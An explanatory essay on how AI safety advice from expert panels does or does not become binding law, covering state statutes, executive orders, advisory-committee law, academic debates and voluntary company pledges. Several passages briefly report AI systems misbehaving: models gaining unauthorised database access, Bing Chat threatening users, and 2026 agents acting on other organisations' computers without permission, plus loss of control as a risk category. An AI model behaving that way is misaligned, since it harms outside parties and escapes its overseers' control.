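# Can Government Expert Panels Produce Binding AI Safety Rules?

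## What makes a rule binding, and what an advisory panel can do

A binding rule is a duty that a court or public authority can enforce with a penalty or an order against whoever breaks it. An advisory panel is a group of experts whom a government convenes to study a question and recommend action. Several governments have set up such panels on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). A panel's report has no legal force of its own. Its advice becomes law only if a legislature writes it into a statute or an agency that already has rule-making power adopts it.

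On 18 November 2026 California's government published recommendations prepared in consultation with four outside experts. One recommendation, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), is that the state should require AI companies to undergo independent safety testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. The state cannot penalise a company for refusing such testing until a legislator turns the recommendation into a bill, both chambers pass it, the governor signs it or the legislature overrides a veto, and a public authority is willing to go to court.

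The companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. These are a type of foundation model, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines by its broad training data, general output and adaptability to many tasks. California, New York and Illinois all set the legal threshold for frontier models at 10^26 arithmetic operations of training computation, and they reserve the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. All three states aim to address "catastrophic risk". Latham & Watkins' client alert *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) summarises this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help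 with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. Experts disagree about how likely such disasters are, but some of the underlying behaviour has been documented. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) cites models that exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

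### From recommendation to penalty

Whoever convenes a panel shapes its advice by choosing its members, its question and its deadline. California Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26*, dated 18 September 2026, gave the state's Government Operations Agency 59 days to consult national experts and report on possible changes to AI safety law. The order listed ideas for the agency to assess, including a requirement that large developers host independent verifiers inside their laboratories for periodic audits. The agency had to assess these ideas but could add others with its experts.

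An expert panel can recommend a statute in detail or stop at principles. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) stops at principles and declines to back any particular bill. A court cannot enforce a principle such as "independent testing" until somebody has settled who may test, what they test for, how often, and what counts as a refusal. The science gives drafters limited help with these decisions. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) says that it remains notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and that there is little agreement on the key risks. The government that asked for a panel's report can also shelve it.

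In American legislatures, only a member can introduce a bill. A governor or an expert can urge one, but if no legislator takes up the idea, it goes no further, usually without a vote, and nobody has to explain why. (In parliamentary systems such as the United Kingdom's, ministers introduce most of the bills that pass, so the choice is largely the government's.) Sponsors decide how much of a panel's advice to use, and they need not wait for a panel. When Bommasani and colleagues published in June 2025, lawmakers in Illinois and New York were already considering bills with annual third-party audits.

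New York's law, the RAISE Act, contains no audit requirement, but Illinois lawmakers kept theirs and amended it. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by the local radio station Rewind 93.5, attributes the amendments to concerns from Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI, the AI developer Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified who may act as auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. They also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue. So a company that the law would regulate and the agency that would administer it both got changes to the wording. Amendments can also reduce the penalties for a breach. California lawmakers cut the maximum penalty in SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI statute, from $10 million to $1 million, according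 to a bill analysis from the California Legislature.

Committees can hold a bill back, and a majority in either chamber can defeat it. Both chambers must agree on identical text, so if the second chamber amends a bill, the first has to vote again. The state Senate approved the amended SB 53 by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). The governor then signs or vetoes the bill, and California's legislature can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024.

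Some laws cannot fully operate until an agency writes the detailed rules. In September 2026, Governor Newsom of California signed a law under which the state will certify independent verification organisations, outside bodies with the technical skill to examine AI models for safety risks. Before any organisation can apply, the Government Operations Agency must write the procedures and criteria, and Newsom set it a deadline of 1 May 2027. An agency in that position can delay a scheme, or set criteria so strict that few applicants qualify. It cannot exceed its powers under the statute, and a court can strike down a rule that does. Some statutes also let an agency accept a substitute for the state's own rules. Illinois's emergency management agency may designate a federal standard as substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer that follows the federal standard then counts as complying.

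Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, each developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. A developer that refuses risks a civil suit and a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state attorney general can sue, so the requirement could go unenforced if that office lacks the staff or the inclination. The penalties are also small for companies of this size, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest developer the audit rule covers.

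The Illinois law also requires much less than the California recommendation would. According to Latham & Watkins, the Illinois auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, for instance by publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents. The auditor does not have to test the model. From 2028, Illinois will be able to penalise a developer for refusing this compliance audit, whereas California is now considering safety testing through all stages of development. Even after a duty becomes law, a court can still find the statute unconstitutional, or Congress can displace it with a federal law, which lawyers call preemption.

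### Whom each instrument binds

A safety requirement can appear in several kinds of document, and a refusal has very different consequences depending on which one it is.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Anyone its text covers, private companies included | A penalty or court order, at the suit of whoever the statute empowers |
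| Regulation | An executive body, using power that a statute gives it | Those whom the statute lets the body regulate | The penalties that the statute provides |
| Executive order | A president or governor | The government's own agencies | Consequences for officials; no penalty for a private developer |
| Code of practice | Usually a public body together with experts and industry | Nobody directly; it sets out one way to meet a legal duty | Nothing for leaving the code, if the company meets the duty by another adequate method |
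| Voluntary commitment | A company | The company, for as long as it chooses | Bad publicity, unless a statute or contract gives the promise legal force |

The European Union complicates the vocabulary, since it gives the name "regulation" to some of its statutes, including its AI Act.

Executive orders are the easiest of these to mistake for rules that bind companies. Newsom's September order has numbered commands, deadlines and the Great Seal of the State, but it commands only the Government Operations Agency. California's constitution leaves lawmaking to the legislature, and to voters through ballot initiatives, while the governor runs the executive branch. He can tell his own officials what to study and when to finish, but he cannot order a private developer to admit auditors unless a statute has already given him that power, as emergency laws sometimes do. The order asks for advice on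 "amendments to existing state laws", which only lawmakers or voters can adopt. Its closing paragraph also disclaims any rights enforceable against the state, so a citizen could not use the order to sue if the agency missed its deadline.

A governor does have indirect means of binding companies, including the state's own purchasing. In March 2026 Newsom told two departments to recommend, within 120 days, new certifications for companies that sell AI products to the state. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls the order "legally modest". A company that dislikes such terms can give up the state's business. Baker Botts' *California Publishes Executive Order on AI* says the order is not enforceable in itself, but emphasizes that it directs agencies to take steps that will bind companies. The two readings are compatible,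 because an agency can bind a supplier through a contract, and can bind an industry through a regulation if an earlier statute gave it the power. The order can prompt an agency to use that power but cannot expand it.

Voluntary commitments can also become legally binding. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, a written account of how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The company decides most of what the framework contains. Under the penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), a developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which again only the attorney general can sue to collect. The framework has to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risk, but the statute does not require an outside audit. A developer that refuses an outside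 test can therefore be penalized if it promised that test in its framework, so a cautious legal department might well decide to promise less.

### Kinds of advisory body

Governments get expert advice from several types of bodies, which people often confuse with regulators. A one-off commission answers a single question and disbands once it has reported, so it has no formal role when lawmakers start to amend its proposals. A standing advisory council, such as the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, can return to a subject year after year. It can complain that a government ignored its last report, but like a commission, it has no power to impose duties.

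Parliamentary committees consist of legislators, but some can still only make recommendations. The House of Commons appoints the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee to examine the work of a government department. The committee's eleven members recommended new legal powers over frontier AI in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), but ministers are free to decline. Many committees in American legislatures have direct power over legislation because they can rewrite the bills that pass through them or refuse to advance them.

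A regulator has statutory powers, typically to demand information, make rules, and impose penalties or ask a court for them. California's Department of Pesticide Regulation, for example, levies fines for breaches of pesticide law. A body can have technical expertise without these powers. The UK's AI Security Institute has an international reputation for testing frontier models, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that it "is not a regulator". It relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee that it will see a new model before release, or that anyone will act if its assessment differs from the company's.

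In the United States, Congress wrote the advisory role into law with the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. It had considered minimum standards for advisory committees on and off since the mid-1950s, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a history from the Administrative Conference of the United States. The act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* (2024), covers almost any committee, council, panel or task force that the president or a federal agency sets up or uses to obtain advice. Congress declared that the function of these bodies "should be advisory only". Unless a statute or presidential directive specifically provides otherwise, the president or a federal officer alone decides what to do about the matters on which a committee reports. A few statutes do give legal effect to experts' conclusions. A committee's charter must name the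 source of authority for any duty that goes beyond advice.

Much of the rest of the act concerns openness and control. Committees must file a charter before they first meet, and they must generally meet in public and keep detailed minutes. A federal official has to attend each meeting and can adjourn it. A committee expires after two years unless the government renews it or a statute sets a different term. In September 2023, President Biden extended more than thirty committees in a single order.

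The act requires the government to reply to some advice. When a presidential advisory committee submits a public report to the president, the president or a delegate has one year to send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction. The section that requires this reply sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply to California's AI panels, because Congress exempted committees that advise state or local officials. The act therefore does not require the governor to explain why he rejects a panel's advice. The panels are limited to advising because no California law has given them any further power.

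## Four views of expert panels and AI safety law

Because a panel can only advise, people disagree about whether convening one is a sensible first step, a way to delay legislation, or an incomplete measure that needs legal power behind it. Others think governments should not write new safety duties for AI developers, whoever advises them. The positions overlap enough that several of the people discussed here would accept large parts of a rival's argument.

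### Advice before legislation

Governor Newsom argued for taking advice first when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with much of the bill's purpose, writing that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences. He objected to how the bill chose its targets. It singled out models by the cost and computation of their training, although a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. It also applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model, whether or not anyone had deployed it in a high-risk setting. A law aimed at the wrong models could give the public a false sense of security and hold back useful work.

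Newsom wanted legislation to draw on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He did not define the phrase, but it suggests evidence about both current and future capabilities. His reasoning assumes that mistakes in a statute are hard to undo, and that experts can prevent enough of them to justify waiting for their advice. Both assumptions are fairly plausible for a law that sets numerical thresholds, since legislators have to pass another bill to change them.

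How long the wait lasts depends on what counts as evidence. If only observed harm counts, taking advice first means waiting for the catastrophe that Newsom said the state could not wait for. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the report of the panel he convened after the veto, chose a much broader definition. They note that evidence-based policy in medicine often gives priority to randomised trials. The science of testing AI is too immature for that, so they also count historical comparison, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode.

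Bommasani and colleagues infer from the history of the tobacco and oil industries that governments should require disclosure and outside verification early. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, and oil companies documented climate risks internally while the public debate went on without those documents. Bommasani and colleagues add that AI companies may not share those industries' motives. They also conclude from the early internet that technical choices can persist long after their risks become clear, which is a reason to act while the choices are still open.

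Bommasani and colleagues also borrow the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report on AI safety by 96 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts on thin evidence may adopt useless measures, and one that waits may be unprepared. The dilemma is less sharp for scams, bias and privacy violations, which had already done documented harm by June 2025. The evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was growing but unclear, and some experts expected such harms within a few years while others thought them decades away. For these risks, Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. They also favour rules that generate evidence, such as access for outside researchers and systems for reporting harmful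 incidents.

So the panel gave lawmakers reasons to legislate under uncertainty, and advice on which laws to pass first. But because its broad definition of evidence includes historical analogies, a panel's conclusions depend heavily on who picks them. A panel that started from a technology whose dangers proved exaggerated might reach a less cautious conclusion.

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026), a former senior counselor to the US commerce secretary, proposes a bipartisan commission to advise Congress. It would make its initial report within six months, so that the Congress taking office in January 2027 could turn to legislation by spring. Members would include the leaders of the congressional committees for technology, commerce and national security, as well as former officials, public interest groups, AI developers, other companies and independent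 experts. Including legislators would speed up legislation, because they could help write the recommendations and then introduce them as bills.

The commission would have four questions to answer:

- What should the federal government do, what capabilities does it need, and what emergency action can it take in the meantime?
- What do the companies that build AI owe the public, what do those that deploy it owe, and how should the government enforce each set of duties?
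- How should developers, government agencies and allied countries share information about risks?
- Which international alliances are most urgent, and what could the United States agree with China?

Baird relies on two precedents. After the Cold War, when some in Congress argued that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had lost its purpose, a congressional commission proposed redirecting American intelligence towards threats such as international terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a task force of the Markle Foundation, which Baird then ran, spent six months on a plan for sharing intelligence between agencies. Agencies began to adopt the plan, the official 9/11 Commission took up its ideas over the next 20 months, and Congress later made them law.

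Both examples come from national security, where the government was reorganising its own agencies and no powerful industry stood to bear the burden. They are also successes that Baird selected, so they show that a commission can work quickly but are weak evidence of how often one does. Although Baird supports taking expert advice, she would impose some of the most demanding duties without waiting for the commission. She would require independent reviewers inside AI companies, and government safety reviews, right away.

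### Panels as a way of delaying or weakening rules

A demand for more evidence favours whoever benefits from the present rules, and in AI the companies facing regulation also hold much of the evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) use this point in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* to argue that lawmakers who set too high a standard of proof will neglect certain risks and make it harder to learn about them. They do not oppose the use of evidence in policy.

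One problem is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much easier to study than others. Researchers can test whether a model produces openly hateful statements, but its effects on society are difficult to predict in a laboratory. A record of safe operation can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it, and Casper and colleagues say the successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

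The researchers who could correct these gaps often depend on the industry. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the top 20 organisations by number of papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues also cite Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, who found that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point received money from big technology companies or worked for them.

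Casper and colleagues then compare AI with earlier disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which companies used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They print three unlabelled quotations and ask the reader to guess the source of each. One is from a doctor's testimony to Congress on tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter in which the California congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and colleagues opposed SB 1047. The passages sound alike, but that doesn't show that the 2024 letter was wrong, since people can sincerely say that the evidence is too weak, and they are sometimes right.

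Their more useful contribution is to distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a food law might ban an ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, as a food law might require nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but not a process rule, because process rules produce the missing evidence at a much lower cost. They list 15 measures that governments could adopt immediately, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments by independent third parties, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one as of February 2025, a government institute for AI.

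They also explain why they would not let companies decide whether to document risks. Lawyers often advise companies against writing down known dangers, because an opponent in a lawsuit can obtain the documents and show them to a jury. A company that investigates its own product carefully may therefore be worse off in court than one that doesn't. A legal duty to document risks requires companies to investigate, and if courts and the public can inspect the results, developers have a reason to manage the risks well.

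The California panel reached a similar position four months after Casper and colleagues published, recommending three process rules: disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues' argument therefore counts against making every rule wait for proof, but much less against using panels.

Critics of the veto still objected to the lost time. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, said in a California State Senate press release that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. He also denied that the bill was not based on evidence, saying that leading AI researchers had helped write it. If that was right, the governor already had expert advice and was choosing which experts to listen to.

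Critics charge that experts with industry ties soften a panel's conclusions. Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, to co-lead the California panel. Fortune (2024) reported that she had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047 and that her AI start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Casper and colleagues raise a related concern about *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article which called for strong evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. Five of its seventeen authors, including Li, had business affiliations that the article did not list. The authors later added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name the companies. Li, Rishi Bommasani and three of their co-authors on the article later worked on the California report.

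These facts establish a conflict of interest, which is a good reason for disclosure, but they do not show that anyone softened the California report. The report recommended outside checks on companies' safety claims and drew lessons from the tobacco industry, and a panel serving developers would have had little reason to do either. Still, nobody knows what a panel without those ties would have written. Governments also cannot easily exclude everyone with a link to industry, because AI companies know more about their own models than anybody else.

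The political scientist Boswell (2008) offers a more general theory of why governments consult experts. In *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, she argues that officials value expertise for its symbolism as well as its content. She identifies three uses of expertise and suggests how to tell them apart.

| Use of expertise | What officials gain | Signs of it |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Better policy | Research matches the organisation's goals; decision-makers read it closely; nobody takes much trouble to publicise it |
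| Legitimising | A reputation for taking knowledge seriously | Research has only loose ties to policy goals and to decision-makers; officials publicise it widely |
| Substantiating | Support for a position they already hold | Research follows the lines of a political dispute; officials publicise it selectively |

Boswell expects organisations to use expert knowledge to gain legitimacy especially when they are what she calls political organisations, which the public judges by their statements and decisions because it cannot easily see the effects of their work. Governments dealing with catastrophic AI risk seem to fit that description. If no catastrophe occurs, voters cannot tell whether a safety rule or luck was responsible, but they can see whether the government consulted respected experts.

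Boswell applied the theory to a research network that the European Commission set up in 2002 to inform immigration policy. One study was due months after ministers had discussed its subject, and another appeared after the relevant directive was in force. Few officials drafting policy knew about the network's work, but the Commission sent glossy brochures about it to legislators, governments and campaign groups. Boswell chose this case because symbolic use was especially likely there, and she treats it as a check that the theory is plausible. The case does not measure how common such use is, and she expects national governments to care more about practical results.

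Expert advice can also protect officials from blame. *The Return of the Expert* (Boswell, 2020), written in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, says that the British government appeared to be using scientific advice as an "insurance policy", so that it could blame the science if things went wrong. An AI panel could protect officials in the same way, whether they follow its advice or decline to act until it has reported.

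However, symbolic use does not always weaken or delay a law, because a government that already wants a rule can use a panel to win support for it. Boswell also describes a tactic of "softening up", in which the Commission keeps a blocked proposal alive by gathering evidence until national governments get used to the idea. The debate over SB 53 was somewhat similar, in that both sides used the panel's report to support their positions. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, Anthropic supported the bill partly because it matched the panel's approach, while trade associations quoted the panel to argue for changes. Boswell expects rivals to use expert evidence this way wherever they agree that evidence should settle their dispute. Her theory gives good grounds for doubting a government's stated reasons for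 convening a panel, but it is rather weak support for predicting that no law will follow.

### Giving experts legal power

Even if a panel works promptly and a legislature follows its advice faithfully, the resulting law is a fixed text, while AI developers keep changing their systems. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who works for Anthropic, call the slowness of law a familiar "pacing" problem, but they think AI poses a deeper one. They argue that governments do not know how to turn their aims into technical requirements, which they call a technical deficit.

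Toy safety rules show what a technical requirement looks like. In Canada, a doll fails the flammability test if its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. No comparable test exists for a "fair" or "robust" AI system. Governments have mostly hoped that private standards bodies would fill the gap, but Hadfield and Clark found that these bodies were producing management procedures. Under one international AI standard, for example, a business sets its own objectives and documents how it pursues them.

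A legislature could give an expert agency the power to write and update rules, so that each change doesn't require a new bill. SB 1047, for example, would have created a Board of Frontier Models that could change by regulation which models the law covered.

Hadfield and Clark doubt that an agency would be enough. Governments struggle to recruit top engineers, and those they do recruit lack the money and incentives to invent new methods of oversight. The two had already proposed an alternative in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), and they develop it in the later paper. It works as follows:

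1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private organisations develop ways of achieving that outcome and apply for a licence to act as regulators.
3. The government licenses those that can show their methods work.
4. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, which can set requirements for it and collect fines.
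5. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

Companies could switch between regulators, which would compete on cost and efficiency. In theory, regulators could not compete by offering weaker protection, because each would have to achieve the government's required outcome to keep its licence. A regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so governments would not have to agree on a single set of rules. In 2024, former Google head Eric Schmidt, who had long favoured leaving AI regulation to industry, called for a market in AI testing companies.

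In the version for frontier models, experts hold real power. Hadfield and Clark use the example of the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer had to hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. An expert group would decide which companies should get a licence based on whether their testing gave "high confidence" that a model did not make such weapons significantly easier to produce. The group would decide what "high confidence" meant and could raise its demands as attackers and models improved, without a new statute.

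Critics of delegation object that unelected experts should not decide how much risk a society accepts. Hadfield and Clark share this concern, which they call a democratic deficit. They say engineers could set safety standards for steam boilers in the nineteenth century because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. AI raises questions on which people disagree because their values differ, such as how to weigh faster innovation against a danger to public health, or what counts as discrimination. Experts can inform these decisions but cannot settle them through expertise alone. Hadfield and Clark therefore propose that elected governments choose the outcomes and experts only find ways to achieve them.

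Their own example suggests that this division will be hard to keep. Someone has to decide whether "high confidence" means a one in a hundred or a one in a million chance of being wrong, and that choice determines how much risk the public bears. In the biological weapons scheme, the expert group makes that decision. A legislature could write a number into the statute, but scientists may not be able to measure such small probabilities, and the number would become outdated like any other fixed text.

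Private regulators might also lack independence, because they would earn their income from the companies they regulate. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this danger and cite two past failures. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were protected from liability for their mistakes. In the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, the aviation authority's oversight was underfunded. Hadfield and Clark also say that competition is difficult to sustain if only two or three companies build a particular type of AI. A few large companies dominate the market for frontier models, so the scheme may work least well where the potential harm is greatest. Clark's employer would be one of the regulated companies, although the proposal would add to its obligations.

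### Against new mandates

Some opponents of new duties place the burden of proof on those who propose them. Casper and colleagues quote several of these opponents, including Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Casado argues that governments should keep to the existing rules until they understand the marginal risks of AI compared with those of other computer systems. Even without a new statute, courts and regulators can apply general laws to harm that involves AI. A premature law can require ineffective precautions and burden developers in one country but not their foreign rivals. Lofgren and her colleagues similarly warned in their letter on SB 1047 that the bill could have unintended consequences for American competitiveness.

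The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against. If so, even a panel of excellent scientists could give lawmakers only a guess, and a low estimate would be no better supported than a high one. The argument is strongest against costly measures that make sense only if the danger is large.

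Trade associations made more practical objections to SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet sent legislators a joint letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces in part. The associations complained that the bill reserved its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. They wrote that small developers can build dangerous models too, and quoted the governor's panel, which had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size and given the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

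They also argued that the disclosure rules could make people less safe. The bill required large developers to send a state office regular summaries of the risks from models they used internally, and criminals or foreign governments might steal those summaries. They thought existing law already protected many whistleblowers. A company could face the maximum penalty for a paperwork error made in good faith, so they wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a breach. Casper and colleagues had dismissed the burden of extra paperwork as practically negligible, but that claim is more plausible when there are no fines.

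Despite these complaints, the three associations opposed SB 53 only "unless amended" and said they wanted a risk-based framework for all frontier models. Accepting their objection about company size would extend the law to more developers. Five other groups, including the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, opposed the bill outright.

Federal officials have gone further towards voluntary arrangements. In January 2025 the Trump administration rescinded an order from President Biden that had required developers of certain powerful models to tell the government how the models performed in red-team tests. Hadfield and Clark report that the administration also told agencies to undo any measures under that order that conflicted with a policy of American leadership in AI. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes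 AI framework, official says* reports that companies are asked to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework covers tests of models' hacking abilities and came weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies.

In October the White House and several leading AI companies followed with a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. On behalf of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions open. Officials and companies can conclude such agreements quickly, without a vote in Congress, and revise them when the technology changes. The people who understand the models best also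 help to write them. These are considerable advantages for anyone who worries that statutes soon become outdated.

The most obvious weakness is that a company can stop complying. Wiener said such promises "rarely work out well for the public". Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a company is complying. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration had still not published the framework it finalised in August. Without the text, independent experts cannot judge whether the tests are any good or whether a company has passed them.

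Anthropic raised a different problem in its letter supporting SB 53. It said that the bill would formalise practices that it and many of its competitors already followed, but that without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models could have growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete. Opponents of mandates can point to the same practices as proof that a law is unnecessary. The two sides disagree about how companies would behave under greater competitive pressure, and the companies' behaviour under less pressure cannot settle that question.

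Hadfield and Clark show that China regulated AI early and in some detail. This complicates the argument, often made by American opponents of regulation, that China will not restrain its own developers. One Chinese technical standard requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Hadfield and Clark do not know how regulation affects the cost or quality of Chinese models, and many of the rules protect the Communist Party's control over information. Still, American companies would not be the only ones with binding rules to follow.

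### Where the four views part

The case for voluntary arrangements depends on companies keeping their commitments even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, for instance when a rival is about to release a stronger model. It also depends on the companies that never signed being few or harmless. Those who want legislation predict that promises will weaken as competition grows. Anyone can test this prediction by comparing a company's published commitments with what it later did.

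People also disagree about how much of a panel's advice legislators keep. It matters which recommendations they drop as well as how many, because they might accept nine inexpensive proposals out of ten and drop the independent verification that made the others credible. Critics who suspect industry influence would expect legislators to drop the costliest duties first.

It is harder to establish whether panels cause laws or merely follow the demand for them. The attacks of 11 September created enormous pressure for change, so Congress might have passed some reform even without the commissions that Baird credits. New York and Illinois lawmakers were already considering AI safety bills when the California panel reported. A panel could still change the contents of a law that was coming anyway, or give a hesitant governor a reason to sign it. Showing this would require finding provisions that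 were absent from earlier bills, or politicians who changed their position after reading the report.

Baird's six months would be quick for a government. The California panel took about nine months from the governor's request to its final report, and it concluded that the evidence on weapons risks and loss of control had grown in the three months between its draft and final versions. How much speed matters depends on the kind of rule. A duty to report serious incidents will probably still be useful when the models have changed completely, but a threshold based on training computation may not be. The case for delegation is therefore strongest for thresholds and test methods, and weaker for disclosure.

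The last disagreement is over whether experts can hold legal power lawfully and independently. Legislators can keep the choice of acceptable risk by giving experts narrow instructions, but these go out of date. Broad instructions let experts keep up with the technology, but also leave them to decide how much danger the public should accept. Many of the people qualified to make that decision have worked for or taken money from the companies it would affect.

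## Are companies' own safety commitments enough?

Opponents of new mandates expect AI companies to keep their safety promises even when no court can enforce them. The leading developers have made such promises since 2023, long enough to compare their words with their actions. The evidence includes studies of the companies' pledges to governments, successive versions of their own policies, and incidents in 2026 in which their AI systems acted on other organisations' computers without permission.

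### How a company regulates itself

Several of the leading developers publish a frontier AI framework. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. They work in roughly the same way:

1. The company chooses which dangers to track, such as hacking or help with biological weapons.
2. For each danger it sets a threshold, a level of ability at which its usual safeguards would no longer be enough.
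3. It tests its models to see whether they have reached the threshold.
4. If a model has reached it, the company adds safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or better protection against theft. Under a strict framework, it also stops training or delays release until the safeguards are ready.
5. Senior executives decide whether the safeguards are good enough. They can also propose changes to the framework.

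This arrangement lets a company correct mistakes quickly. After a year under its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It concluded that testing every three months led to rushed work, and extended the interval to six months. The change may well have been sensible, but Anthropic was extending a deadline it had itself missed.

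Competition makes safety commitments harder to keep. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run them. A developer that takes on such burdens alone may fall behind, and its restraint protects few people if a rival releases an equally dangerous model.

Customers and governments know little about unreleased models or failed tests, so they struggle to tell a careful company from a careless one, and the careful company gets little reward. A company that breaks a purely voluntary commitment also pays no fine.

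### Pledges to the White House and in Seoul

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks, labeling AI-generated images and sound, and protecting model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two team members independently scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

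The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. (The results section gives this average as 22.9%, but it cannot exceed 21% with eleven zeros and no score above 66.7%.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

A zero means the team found no adequate public evidence, so it does not prove the company broke its commitment. Companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments, and describing security measures in detail can help thieves. Some high scores are equally unreliable. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated content, many of them because they made no image or audio models.

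It is also unclear whether the pledges changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group did better because its practices were already closer to the commitments. The White House created no system for monitoring compliance, so nobody recorded what the companies were doing before they signed.

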